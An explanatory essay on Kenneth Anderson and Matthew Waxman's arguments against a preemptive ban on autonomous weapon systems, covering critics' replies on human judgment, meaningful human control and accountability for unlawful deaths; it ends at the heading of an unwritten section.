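# Criticisms of Kenneth Anderson's case against banning autonomous weapons, and his replies

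## What did Anderson and Waxman propose instead of a ban?

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Since 2012, governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued over a preemptive ban, a treaty that would prohibit such weapons before armies use them widely. Kenneth Anderson, a law professor at American University in Washington, opposed a ban from the start. Writing mostly with Matthew Waxman of Columbia Law School, he argued that the law of armed conflict, the international law on how war is fought, already covers these weapons. He argued that states should work out the details gradually, through their own legal checks and standards agreed with one another.

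Anderson became head of the arms division of Human Rights Watch in 1991, according to the Carnegie Council's *Kenneth Anderson*, two decades before it launched the campaign he opposed. Waxman had held senior posts at the State Department, the Defense Department and the National Security Council, according to the author note to Anderson and Waxman's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). American University Washington College of Law lists automation, robotics and AI as the most recent of Anderson's fields. The main critics of their position are Christof Heyns, who called for a moratorium as a UN special rapporteur, the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro, the international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell, the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, and Human Rights Watch.

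### In, on and out of the loop

The definition above comes from a 2012 US Defense Department directive. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that directive, and Human Rights Watch (2023) found the definition almost unchanged.

Military writers describe the human role by its place in a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack it and firing. With a human in the loop, the machine fires only when a person gives the order. With a human on the loop, the machine starts the attack while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes once the machine is activated.

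Real weapons don't fit these labels well. The American Phalanx guns on warships and Israel's Iron Dome shoot down incoming missiles and rockets under human supervision, but the threats can arrive before the supervisor has time to think. In *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems–But Not Cyber-Weapons?* (2016), Anderson called the operator's role in such systems "more decorative than real". Human Rights Watch therefore counts a weapon as fully autonomous if its supervisor has no practical chance to override it. Anderson considers landmines outside the debate because they merely react to a footstep and do not choose among targets.

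### The rules already in force

An attacker using any weapon must observe distinction and proportionality. Distinction is the duty to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. There is no formula for what counts as excessive. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), their fullest statement of the position, Anderson and Waxman likened this judgment to weighing apples against oranges, and noted that some military lawyers reason from one past case to the next. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians, which is largely the job of commanders during planning.

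A weapons review takes place before an army fields the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers judge the weapon itself, which fails if nobody can aim it at a specific target or if by nature it causes combatants needless suffering, as a shell filled with glass that X-rays cannot detect would. In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) add that a weapon fails if its effects cannot be controlled after release, as with a virus. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it has long carried out such reviews, and in the 1990s Defense Department lawyers rejected blinding lasers.

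### Two documents of November 2012

On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*. They asked states to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons through a binding international instrument and national laws. Anderson pointed out in *Human Rights Watch Report on Autonomous Weapons* (2012) that they also asked states to begin reviewing technologies and components that could lead to such weapons. The two groups' initial evaluation was also that fully autonomous weapons appeared unable to comply with existing law. The report became the manifesto of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of advocacy groups.

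Two days later the Department of Defense (2012) issued Directive 3000.09, signed by Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), no country had previously announced a policy on fully autonomous weapons. The directive's central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Wittes, 2012, *Pentagon Directive on "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"*). Much of the rest concerns failures that might lead a weapon to engage something its users never intended. The directive's list of causes, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduced, includes coding errors, lost communications and enemy cyber attacks.

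In April 2013, Anderson compared the Pentagon's directive with Human Rights Watch's call for a ban on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. He read the directive as extending the Pentagon's existing weapons review back to the start of research, partly to ensure that any autonomous function was intentional. Human Rights Watch wanted to ban the whole category. Anderson reported that its staff had told him their proposed ban on "development" was narrower than readers might assume, but he said such limits would count only once the organisation put them in writing. Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, later observed that the two sides were hardly discussing the same thing, since the directive dealt with weapons then in development and the call for a ban rested largely on predictions about the distant future.

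### Autonomy by small steps

Anderson and Waxman had worked out their position before either document appeared. *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (Anderson and Waxman 2012), a draft dated 5 April, claims that machines will take over lethal functions gradually, and the later texts build on this claim. One of its examples is a small armed robot that scouts ahead of peacekeepers who fear snipers. The first model looks for the signature of enemy weapons and alerts an operator, who decides whether to shoot. The next model begins the attack itself, and the operator can only veto it. The 2013 paper adds a version that fires on its own and asks permission only when it expects collateral damage above a set level. An enemy may also learn to jam the radio link, and designers may respond by removing it.

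No one in this sequence sets out to build a killer robot. Anderson and colleagues pointed out that engineers who can build a nearly autonomous weapon with a human override can probably reprogram it to work without the human, with little change to the hardware. Anderson's 2016 paper also denies that autonomy is a property of a weapon as a whole. A system might choose its own targets among missiles but not among people, or in clear weather but not in rain. Anderson therefore finds it useful to ask which function the machine performs by itself and what the people around it still do.

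The view that weapon autonomy grows in this way, and that rules should grow with it through national practice and shared standards, can be called incrementalism. As part of it, Anderson and Waxman predicted that some autonomy is inevitable, because faster combat favours faster machines, governments want to protect their soldiers, and civilian industry is developing the sensors and software for its own purposes, such as self-driving cars. They still expected genuine autonomy to remain rare for the foreseeable future, confined to jobs where speed or some similar pressure makes it necessary. Even if the prediction is right, states might agree to forgo a particular use of the technology, so Anderson and Waxman needed a separate argument about why treaties fail.

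They also thought some of these weapons might spare civilians. Soldiers misidentify targets, and they shoot out of fear or in revenge. A machine has no life to protect and could wait longer before firing. Speed may help too, because less can change between identifying a target and hitting it. Anderson and colleagues cite Libya in 2011, where NATO's manned aircraft were reportedly too slow, and could not stay overhead long enough, to hit moving vehicles accurately in a city full of civilians, so the alliance asked Washington for drones. The example supports the point about speed and endurance, but it is weak evidence for autonomy, since people were flying those drones by remote control. The humanitarian claim is about what machines might become able to do, and it serves as an argument against a ban because a ban that covered research would prevent anyone from finding out.

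### Lawful without weighing lives

Anderson and Waxman's proposal depends on their argument that autonomy does not make a weapon unlawful in itself. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature only if nobody can direct it at a specific target, and a machine with reliable enough targeting information can be directed this way even if no person makes the final choice. The legality of each use still depends on the place. An autonomous system hunting submarines will rarely encounter civilians. In a crowded town it would have to distinguish fighters from residents and then judge proportionality, and Anderson and Waxman concede in their Hoover paper that engineers were a long way from building a machine that could do so, "even in basic conceptualizing".

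Anderson and Waxman suggested a way to avoid having to teach early systems to weigh a target's value against the risk to human life. The systems could follow a fixed rule not to fire, or to ask an operator first, if any human is within a specified radius of the target. Suppose the radius is 200 metres, the target is an unmanned radar station in open desert, and a shepherd is standing 150 metres away. A commander might lawfully attack after deciding that the radar was worth the risk to the shepherd. The machine would hold its fire without making that decision. The rule would therefore prevent some attacks that the law allows.

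The example shows that a weapon can select and engage targets by itself and comply with the proportionality rule without applying it, but it covers only a narrow class of weapons. Such a system could hardly be used against people, since a human target would always be inside the radius. It also relies on sensors that can find someone behind a wall. Proportionality protects civilian property too, so an empty apartment block next to the radar would require another rule. In the 2017 chapter, Anderson and Waxman changed the condition so that the weapon holds fire if it detects any civilian presence. This is harder than it looks because the machine must first tell a civilian from a soldier, which is the same problem that the rule of distinction raises.

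Anderson and Waxman wanted lawyers, engineers and commanders to settle numbers such as the radius, and how certain the machine must be before it treats an object as a target, together while the weapon was still being designed. They warned that once a state has fixed the design and spent the money, its legal reviewers may end up looking for ways to justify the weapon.

### Reviews at home, standards among allies

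Anderson and Waxman proposed that the United States review automated weapons from the research stage onwards, with special scrutiny for any that select and engage targets themselves. It should publish its principles and explain the legal reasoning behind its decisions. The Pentagon would have to keep test results from adversaries, but it could share them with military allies and be open about its procedures, including its standards and metrics. Common standards would then form among NATO members and technologically advanced Asian allies, spread through discussion with other states, and perhaps one day become a basis for export controls. Anderson and Waxman offered as a model the *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to the law of cyber warfare by experts whom a NATO-affiliated centre had brought together. In *Don't Ban Armed Robots in the U.S.*, published in The New Republic in October 2013, they cited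 a British government statement that existing law already offered a strong framework and that responsible states should develop common standards within it.

Anderson and Waxman ask defence ministries to discuss things they prefer to keep quiet, and they acknowledged the risk of "papering over enormous practical and policy difficulties". Their partial answer was for states to be open about their procedures, which would let outsiders see how a state tests its weapons but not whether a given weapon passed.

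Anderson and Waxman opposed waiting as firmly as they opposed a ban. In the Hoover paper, they argue that engineers were already making choices that would be hard to reverse, and that international expectations take years to form. If a government stayed silent, others would shape those expectations, whether they wanted a ban or no constraints at all. Anderson and Waxman therefore reject both the view that the subject was science fiction until a working system existed and the view that Washington should not restrict itself while future threats were unknown.

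### From the 2012 draft to the 2017 chapter

The *Policy Review* essay that grew out of the April 2012 draft appeared in the December–January issue. It dealt mainly with how the Pentagon should make policy, because Human Rights Watch had not yet begun its campaign. In the Hoover paper of April 2013, Anderson and Waxman turned to the arguments for a ban. They wrote that it was misguided to hope for a multilateral treaty prohibiting or regulating autonomous weapon systems, and they preferred to let less formal processes take the lead.

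Anderson and Waxman conceded more in the 2014 article, written with Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israel Defense Forces' international law department. The three wrote that some international instrument was "probably needed eventually", but they still rejected both a ban and a moratorium, which would pause development and use until states agreed on a framework. Their proposed instrument would confirm that existing law applies, set out what commanders must know before deploying such a weapon, and possibly require a human override or a minimum standard for sensors. National rules would form one tier below it and guidance for manufacturers and armed forces another, and work on all three would proceed in parallel.

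Anderson was less accommodating when he wrote alone in 2016. He had made a similar argument in a Hoover Institution essay the year before. He asked why diplomats were in such a hurry over weapons that mostly did not exist when cyber-weapons, already in use and spreading, had prompted no comparable campaign. He called a preemptive ban a moral mistake and international discussions tied to a treaty process "by many years premature". The 2017 chapter, again written with Waxman, is milder. They wrote that good regulation might well require a treaty eventually, most likely a new protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which states had been discussing the subject since 2014. But they wanted a long period of national practice and informal exchange to come first, so that a treaty would record standards that states already followed.

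## Must a human make each decision to kill?

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic called for a ban partly because they doubted that a machine could ever follow the rules of distinction and proportionality in the confusion of battle, and because they thought it would lack the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from shooting. In the Hoover paper, Anderson and Waxman accepted that machines might never be good enough, but they objected to anyone being certain of this so early in the research. "No basis exists for such sweeping conclusions about the future of technology," they wrote. In 2017 they softened this slightly to "no solid basis".

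Anderson and Waxman quote a passage from *Losing Humanity* that gives only an initial evaluation, but they treat it as a flat assertion about all future machines, however advanced. An initial evaluation also creates a problem for the campaigners, because a provisional finding about technology is a better reason for a pause than for a permanent ban.

### What a machine would have to judge

Distinction is hard to apply. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, reviewed the Red Cross guidance on when this happens. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations, or to kill or injure people or destroy things that the law protects. It must cause the harm in a single step, and its purpose must be to help one side against the other. A man digging beside a road at night might be burying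 a bomb or mending a pipe, and the two would look much the same on camera. Asaro contrasted this with chess, whose rules need no interpretation. Computers mastered chess some forty years later than early enthusiasts had predicted.

Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, concluded that whether a human must make each decision to kill may depend on the situation. A weapon set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law, but one that has to distinguish a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. Heyns was close to Anderson and Waxman on the facts, and accepted their argument that a machine can hold its fire longer than a frightened soldier.

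Progress in AI since 2012 has favoured Anderson and Waxman on this narrow point. Asaro wrote that human judgment exceeds any conceivable system of fixed rules, and any computational system. The AI systems of 2026 learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and they interpret photographs, ambiguous instructions and legal texts well enough to make Asaro's claim about all computational systems look much weaker. This progress does not show that a weapon can comply with the laws of war. A weapon has to judge from poor video, perhaps with its radio link jammed, while an enemy tries to deceive it, and nobody can correct a mistake after it has fired.

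Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer at the University of Copenhagen, argued in the *Harvard National Security Journal* in 2023 that fear, fatigue and biased reasoning make soldiers bad at obeying the law, and that machines will eventually do better. In May 2025 the journal published two critical responses and his reply. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, traced some of his evidence to its sources. A figure of 94.78 per cent accuracy in recognising objects came from a company's own material, and a figure of nearly 95 per cent for recognising weapons came from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels.

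Even a correct accuracy figure of 95 per cent can mislead. Suppose a detector is right 95 per cent of the time about both armed and unarmed people, and it scans a crowd of 1,000 in which 20 carry guns. It will flag 19 of those 20 as armed, along with 49 people who have no gun.

The other critic, Marta Bo, objected that an accuracy rate measured on one set of data may not hold in new circumstances. Heller, in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replied that soldiers have the same problem, since no exercise can give them a realistic fear of death. A machine, he argued, can be trained on far more situations, and its training doesn't need to reproduce fear. He also argued that much of the law depends on things anyone can see, such as a uniform, a white flag or raised hands. He conceded that some cases do need human judgment, such as his own example of two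 boys playing with toy guns.

Heller is right that the comparison should be with real soldiers, but it has to allow for how errors spread. A fault in shared software is present in every weapon that runs it, while a soldier's mistake is usually limited to that soldier. Heller's test is still demanding, because a state may use an autonomous weapon system in a given situation only if it proves that the machine would obey the law at least as well as soldiers would. He expects machines to meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in dense cities. Heyns, who wanted a moratorium, also put the burden of proof on the state.

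### Killing without a human decision

Heyns's main objection was that it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, whether soldiers or civilians, even if they could obey the law and save lives overall. If it is wrong, he held, no gain in accuracy from better sensors and software can make up for it. He reasoned that a person has to take the decision to use lethal force and bear the moral burden of each death. He wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality", and compared letting them make the decision to using a mechanised pesticide. He also argued that handing them the decision removes the moment in which someone might have reconsidered.

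Heyns also worried about holding machines to the minimum that the law expects of soldiers. Some soldiers fall below that minimum, but others show mercy to an enemy they could lawfully shoot, which a machine built only to meet the minimum would never do. Designers could program a weapon to be cautious, as in Anderson and Waxman's rule that it must hold its fire when anyone is near the target, but this would not be mercy. Heyns's appeal to history is less convincing. He traced the founding of the United Nations to leaders who had made the central decisions in two world wars and felt the consequences. Those leaders did not pick individual targets, and national leaders would still decide whether to go to war if their armies used autonomous weapon systems.

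In *Banning Autonomous Weapons* (2023), O'Connell took a stricter position than Heyns, one she had already defended in her essay *Banning Autonomous Killing*. She argues that the prohibition on force between states, the right to life and the basic rules of conduct in war derive from moral principles, so governments cannot weaken them through reinterpretation, new treaties or changes in custom. On this view, autonomous weapons are already unlawful, and an express ban would mainly help people understand existing law. Even if engineers made the weapons fully predictable, she considers the lack of a human conscience an insurmountable barrier, because a computer can mimic compassion but cannot feel it. She compares killing by machine to the robotic slaughter of cattle, and she believes that even a deeply impaired person who makes the wrong decision shows the victim more respect than a machine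 could.

People can agree that a principle cannot change and still disagree about what it requires. Anderson and Waxman also say that they are applying existing law as it stands, and they reach the opposite conclusion. O'Connell's separate argument from unpredictability applies to fewer cases than she suggests. She fears that a weapon sent against members of Islamic State might learn to attack Iranian protesters, whom Iran's government also calls terrorists. Software that keeps learning after release poses this danger, but an army can freeze the software before it fields the weapon. The system will then not change its own limits, though it may still behave in ways its users did not expect.

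The philosopher Robert Sparrow tried in *Robots and Respect* (2016) to explain why a machine's decision to kill would be disrespectful. He argued that attackers must respect even their enemies' humanity, and that autonomous targeting fails to do so. He admitted that the argument works best if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a tool that soldiers use, he thought, what counts as respect is largely a matter of convention, but he still favoured a prohibition.

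Heller regards an autonomous weapon as a tool, because people decide which kinds of target it will attack. He points to older weapons such as the CAPTOR, a naval mine that releases a torpedo, and to "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot into an area without knowing who is there. Schwarz and Renic reply that a soldier who fires blind still understands what it means to kill a person and can take responsibility for it. They doubt that someone who programmed a system beforehand, without knowing exactly what it would do, has made the same decision.

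### Dignity against fewer deaths

In a 2017 chapter, Anderson and Waxman answered the ethicist Wendell Wallach's version of the moral argument, which they considered the fullest. They did not mention Heyns or O'Connell there, nor did they name O'Connell in the text of the Hoover paper. Their replies therefore address her type of argument but not her own statement of it.

They wrote that a ban on machines deciding to kill rests on a moral principle "that one either accepts or does not accept", and they did not accept it. They allowed that a death may lose some dignity when a machine chooses it, but argued that dignity must at some point give way if the machine kills fewer people and does less damage. In the Hoover paper, Anderson and Waxman had already said that what matters morally is whether the attacker behaves consistently and performs to a specified level. They considered it less fundamental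 whether the attacker comes in a human or machine "package".

Later in the 2017 chapter they proposed that the rules should be neutral between human and machine, with no advance preference for the human. This does not fit well with their earlier point about dignity. If dignity must give way at some point, it has some weight, and a machine only slightly better than a soldier might not be good enough to outweigh it. A neutral rule would favor that machine because it gives dignity no weight. Their example is a machine that does a "vastly better job", so it does not show which view they would take in a close case.

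Anderson and Waxman also expected that people who had come to trust driverless cars and surgical robots because they were safer would want the same technology in weapons, and might think it wrong not to use it. Heyns had answered the comparison to surgical robots in 2013 by pointing out that they do not decide to kill. A driverless car kills someone only when something has gone wrong, whereas an autonomous weapon is meant to kill its target. O'Connell held that a shift in public attitudes could not alter the principle.

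### Is human judgment already part of the law?

Asaro's objection is harder to treat as a matter of moral taste, because he presents it as a reading of the law. He argued that the law of armed conflict presupposes that humans apply it. Proportionality sets no fixed values for a target or the lives near it, so the attacker has to decide what each is worth while making the judgment. In his view, the law therefore imposes a duty to consider those lives, and a program that reached the same answer would not have fulfilled that duty. Asaro compared this to the courts, where defendants are entitled to have people hear their case and question how the rules apply to it. Likewise, officers may delegate their authority only to another responsible person.

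Asaro argued that if a machine can tell civilians from fighters more reliably than any soldier can, it should advise the soldier, who would still decide whether to fire. He also replied to the argument that machines are free of fear and panic. Remote control, he said, already takes soldiers out of danger and relieves much of that pressure while leaving the decision to fire with them.

Asaro quoted the sentence about accepting or not accepting the principle from Anderson and Waxman's April 2012 draft. He replied that the principle does not stand alone, since it is implicit in the law. Anderson and Waxman used nearly the same sentence again in 2013 and 2017 without discussing his reply, though in 2017 they listed his article as further reading. The sentence does not answer him, because a reader who rejects the moral principle still has to decide whether Asaro has read the law correctly.

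Anderson and Waxman suggest an answer elsewhere in the chapter. None of the tests in a weapons review concerns who makes the final choice of target, so in their view supporters of a ban are asking for new law. They add that before launching the weapon, commanders must still judge whether civilians are likely to be present, what the attack should achieve and what the weapon can and cannot do. Humans therefore still deliberate, but earlier and about the attack as a whole.

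The disagreement is then about how closely human judgment must be involved in each death. Asaro requires it "in each and every case". That requirement is hard to derive solely from the fact that the rules address human beings. An officer who orders artillery fire on an enemy position makes one decision and does not consider every soldier there. Asaro is also not fully consistent about whether the duty is already law. He calls it a legal requirement "in many important instances", but later writes that killing without human judgment "should be illegal", which suggests that it is not illegal yet. His reading is most persuasive for a weapon that searches a wide area for hours and picks targets nobody foresaw, because its commander has little to deliberate about beforehand. It is much less persuasive for a ship's gun that shoots down missiles.

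### Meaningful human control

By the mid-2010s, diplomats at the CCW were discussing a requirement of "meaningful human control", under which a person must play a real part in each use of force. What counts as a real part is disputed. Anderson and Waxman thought the phrase attracted support because it was ambiguous. In their view, the United States could say that its weapons already met the standard, campaigners would read it as banning every truly autonomous system, and some other military powers would endorse it while building such systems in secret.

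O'Connell later read the phrase much as Anderson and Waxman had predicted campaigners would. She endorsed Noel Sharkey's version, in which the operator understands the full situation of a specific attack, can notice unexpected changes, can call the attack off and has time to think about its significance. She wrote that requiring this level of human involvement amounts to a ban on autonomous systems. But the Pentagon directive's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is no more precise than the campaigners', and Anderson and Waxman themselves traced the idea of human control to that directive.

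Their deeper objection was that the standard of meaningful human control conflicts with the structure of the law. Necessity, distinction, proportionality and humanity are all about effects on people in war, they argued, while the standard requires a particular way of fighting whatever its effects. They understand the principle of humanity to be about sparing people harm, which does not require humans to operate the weapons. This is a reasonable answer to Heyns, who had cited the same principle to support keeping humans in the loop.

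However, the law judges attacks by more than their effects. Anderson and Waxman explain in the same chapter that a commander's decision must be judged on the information available at the time, not with hindsight. A commander who shells a town without trying to check for civilians has broken the law even if nobody is hurt. The law therefore already regulates how people decide. This gives Asaro some support, but it doesn't settle whether a person must decide about each target.

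### A thousand engagements

An invented example shows where the two sides disagree. In 1,000 engagements, soldiers acting alone make 50 wrongful strikes and a machine acting alone makes 20. If having a human review the machine's decisions cuts its wrongful strikes to 15, both sides can accept the review, since Asaro gets the human decision he wants and Anderson and Waxman get fewer wrongful strikes.

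If review raises the figure to 30, Asaro disagrees with Anderson and Waxman. The figure could rise because the delay gives civilians time to walk into the target area, or because reviewers can order strikes that the machine would have held back. Asaro would keep the reviewer, because he wants human review even of a process that measurably outperforms humans. The neutral rule that Anderson and Waxman propose would remove the reviewer. Heller would too, because he wants humans in the loop only where the machine cannot be trusted.

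Anderson and Waxman would keep to the agreement at 15 only until a new machine made 10 wrongful strikes by itself. Asaro would accept review only if the reviewer had training, good information and time to deliberate. He warned that a person who merely approves targets from a list may be no better than an automaton. Schwarz and Renic cite an account in which a person working with the Pentagon's Project Maven, which uses AI to suggest targets, could sign off on as many as 80 an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

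Real figures of this kind are hard to obtain. Bo pointed out that good statistics on human targeting errors may not exist, in which case the 50 is as uncertain as the 20. Heyns's objection applies just as much to the enemy soldiers whom the machine kills lawfully in the other engagements, so a lower error rate does not answer it.

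## Who answers for unlawful deaths, and does lower risk make war easier to start?

Even an autonomous weapon that makes fewer wrongful strikes than soldiers do will make some. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considered the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine itself, found that none could fairly be held responsible, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. Lawyers speak of an accountability gap when a weapon causes unlawful deaths and no person can fairly answer for them.

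One weapon Sparrow described was LOCAAS, a small turbine-powered munition. The US Air Force wanted it to find and destroy targets such as air-defence missiles by itself. Suppose an army operator marks out a search area near the front, sets a similar munition to look for missile trucks and launches it. Twenty minutes later it finds an ambulance with mud over its red cross, classes it as a missile truck and destroys it, killing the driver, a medic and two patients. The enemy is jamming the radio link, so nobody can call off the strike. The munition has passed its weapons review, and no one has reported an ambulance in the area.

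### From the operator to the manufacturer

A war crime generally requires someone to act wilfully, which Crootof (2016) explains in *War Torts* as acting intentionally or recklessly. A reckless person sees that something may happen and accepts the risk. An operator who knew that ambulances used the road and launched anyway could face trial, as could one who launched a munition into a crowded city knowing it could not tell vehicles apart. The operator in the example did not know of any ambulance, and ordinary carelessness is not enough for a war crime.

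The commander might be liable under the doctrine of command responsibility, which applies to superiors who knew or should have known that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a crime, and who failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) identifies four obstacles to holding the commander liable. The subordinate must commit a crime, and a machine cannot have criminal intent. The commander must also have known enough about the danger, had effective control, and been able to prevent or punish the act. In this case, nobody could have stopped the munition because the link was jammed, and a munition cannot be punished.

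The "should have known" standard is also narrower than it seems. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry", so a commander who had received no warning had no duty to look for one. Human Rights Watch asks whether a mistake by one robot would put commanders on notice about others of the same model. If they run identical software, it surely should, at least for similar vehicles in similar conditions. Suppose another munition of this model had destroyed an ambulance in March. A commander who read the report and launched one in April, with no repair or new restriction, would be accepting a known risk. Prosecutors could then charge him with his own recklessness, without needing a guilty subordinate. The gap is therefore widest for the first accident of each kind, provided the army investigates it and tells its commanders.

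A programmer who deliberately made the munition attack ambulances would be a criminal, but one who forgot to include muddy ambulances in the training images would not. Human Rights Watch adds that programmers and operators could each blame the other. Crootof is less worried about this, because courts regularly sort out such disputes.

The families could sue the manufacturer under product liability law, which makes companies pay for harm from defective products. But they would have to show a defect, and the munition may have worked exactly as designed. To prove that the design itself was defective, they would want to compare it with a safer alternative, which may not exist. In the United States, contractors are also immune if they followed the government's specifications and did not deliberately mislead the military. Heyns points out that victims would have to sue in a foreign country, often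 without the money to do so. International law offers them little help. Crootof quotes Anderson's own 2004 declaration in litigation over the herbicide Agent Orange, in which he stated that international law does not generally provide for civil liability, even for individuals.

A human crew that made the same mistake might not face trial either. In October 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none with a crime, because its investigators found that those involved had not known they were attacking a hospital. An honest mistake is seldom a war crime. But a human crew would have looked at the ambulance, could explain why it seemed to be a target, and might lose a command over the mistake, while with the munition nobody is in that position.

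### Making the whole side responsible

Anderson and Waxman replied in the Hoover paper that criminal trials are only one of many ways to enforce the law of armed conflict. They thought the law protects people best when it binds a whole side, through its planning, rules of engagement and weapons reviews. They expected some people would still be held accountable for grossly improper decisions about design or use. They also thought programming could expose decisions to closer scrutiny, because value judgments that soldiers make in their heads would be written into code. They argued that if machines did reduce the harm of war, it would be a mistake to give that up "simply in order to satisfy an a priori principle" that there must always be a human to hold accountable.

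In the 2017 chapter, Anderson and Waxman described the problem more fully, accepting that soldiers cannot be expected to understand the programming in any serious way and that planners cannot know exactly how the machine will perform in battle. They then put individual accountability aside and repeated their reply, adding that sanctions and other pressure can penalize a side that breaks the law. The chapter lists *Losing Humanity* among its sources but not *Mind the Gap*, and it does not examine the obstacles to command responsibility.

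Their critics concede part of this. Human Rights Watch accepts that it would be relatively easy to hold the state that used the weapon responsible, and Heyns suggested that a stronger emphasis on state responsibility might be needed, except where armed groups use the weapons. But Human Rights Watch also argues that punishing individuals deters others and shows victims that their lives mattered. The deterrence argument is about consequences, so it is unfair to reduce the demand for a responsible human to an a priori principle. It is harder to say how much the munition would weaken deterrence. The threat of prison cannot prevent an accident that nobody foresaw, though it might make officers more careful about where they release such a weapon.

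The point about code is weaker than it looks. Crootof cites Gary Marchant and colleagues, who observed that teams write programs with millions of lines and no member knows the whole program. Systems that learn from examples are even harder to inspect, and Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) warns that their opacity can hide both the cause of a failure and who is responsible. Investigators would learn more than they could from the code if they had a recording of the munition's camera footage and its confidence that the vehicle was a missile truck. Heyns proposed such recordings, with a compulsory review of the footage after every lethal use, and suggested that armies name the responsible person in advance. Naming someone would give the army a person to question and discipline, but it could not make an officer who had done nothing wrong guilty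 of a war crime.

### What did the state do wrong?

A state is responsible under international law only if it has breached an obligation. The munition is easy to link to the state, since its army launched it, but a breach may be difficult to find because the legality of an attack does not depend on hindsight. If the facts show that the operator and the commander both acted reasonably, the government can call the strike a tragic mistake and deny that the state broke any rule. Those facts may then protect the state as well as the two officers.

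Beard (2014) argued that the difficulty of holding individuals culpable foreshadows fundamental problems in holding states responsible, and that accountability depends on human judgment. Pacholska (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, disagrees, arguing that military AI raises no unique issues for state responsibility. The ambulance case partly supports both views. A government could offer the same defence after a pilot's honest mistake, so the difficulty is not unique to autonomy. But investigators can ask whether it was reasonable for the pilot to mistake the ambulance for a missile truck, and there is no agreed way to apply that test to a munition.

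Lawyers can also look for a breach before the attack. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin 2022) considers acts and omissions in development as well as in use. If the army never tested the munition on ambulances, or did not check for a nearby field hospital, the state may have failed in its duty to review the weapon or to take precautions. Anderson and Waxman had this kind of responsibility in mind, but it gives the families nothing if the army tested and checked properly.

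A government might also plead force majeure, which excuses a state when an unforeseen event beyond its control prevents it from meeting an obligation. *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict* (Albader, 2023) examines whether this excuse could cover AI errors. A state cannot use the excuse if it assumed the risk of the event, and it arguably assumes the risk of misidentification when it releases a weapon that it knows sometimes misidentifies vehicles.

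Crootof proposes addressing the problem of fault by borrowing from tort law, which makes people pay for injuries they cause even when they have committed no crime. Courts expanded tort law during the Industrial Revolution to deal with accidents involving machines. She wants international law to recognise "war torts", serious violations of the law of armed conflict for which a state must pay compensation. For autonomous weapons she favours strict liability, so victims' families would not have to prove that anyone had been careless. She argues that states are best placed to make the weapons safe, have enough money to pay, and would use them less freely if accidents were expensive. She shares Anderson and Waxman's doubts about a ban, but she specifies who should compensate the families, which their reply does not.

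Her main precedent involves a weapon with people in the loop. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had labelled the airliner an F-14 fighter, and the crew authorised the shot despite data suggesting the aircraft was no threat. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and the United States contested the court's jurisdiction. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting fault, and the navy never publicly punished anyone.

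This case partly supports Anderson and Waxman, because a human decided to fire and no individual was held accountable. But it gives less reason to expect accountability from states, because payment took eight years and depended on Washington's agreement. Crootof thinks governments might accept liability more readily if it carried no accusation of crime. She notes that the United States voluntarily paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007, without accepting a legal duty to do so. But she also cites research on cross-border environmental damage, for which states negotiated more than a dozen liability treaties but brought few into force.

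An injured state may be too weak to press a claim, or the victims may be citizens of the government that launched the munition. An article in Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) explains that other states can then act, because every state owes compliance with the fundamental rules of the law of armed conflict to the international community as a whole. They would still need a court with jurisdiction. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (2022) points out that individual and state responsibility operate together, so a reckless officer can still be held responsible when the state is made to pay.

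### Safer wars, and perhaps more of them

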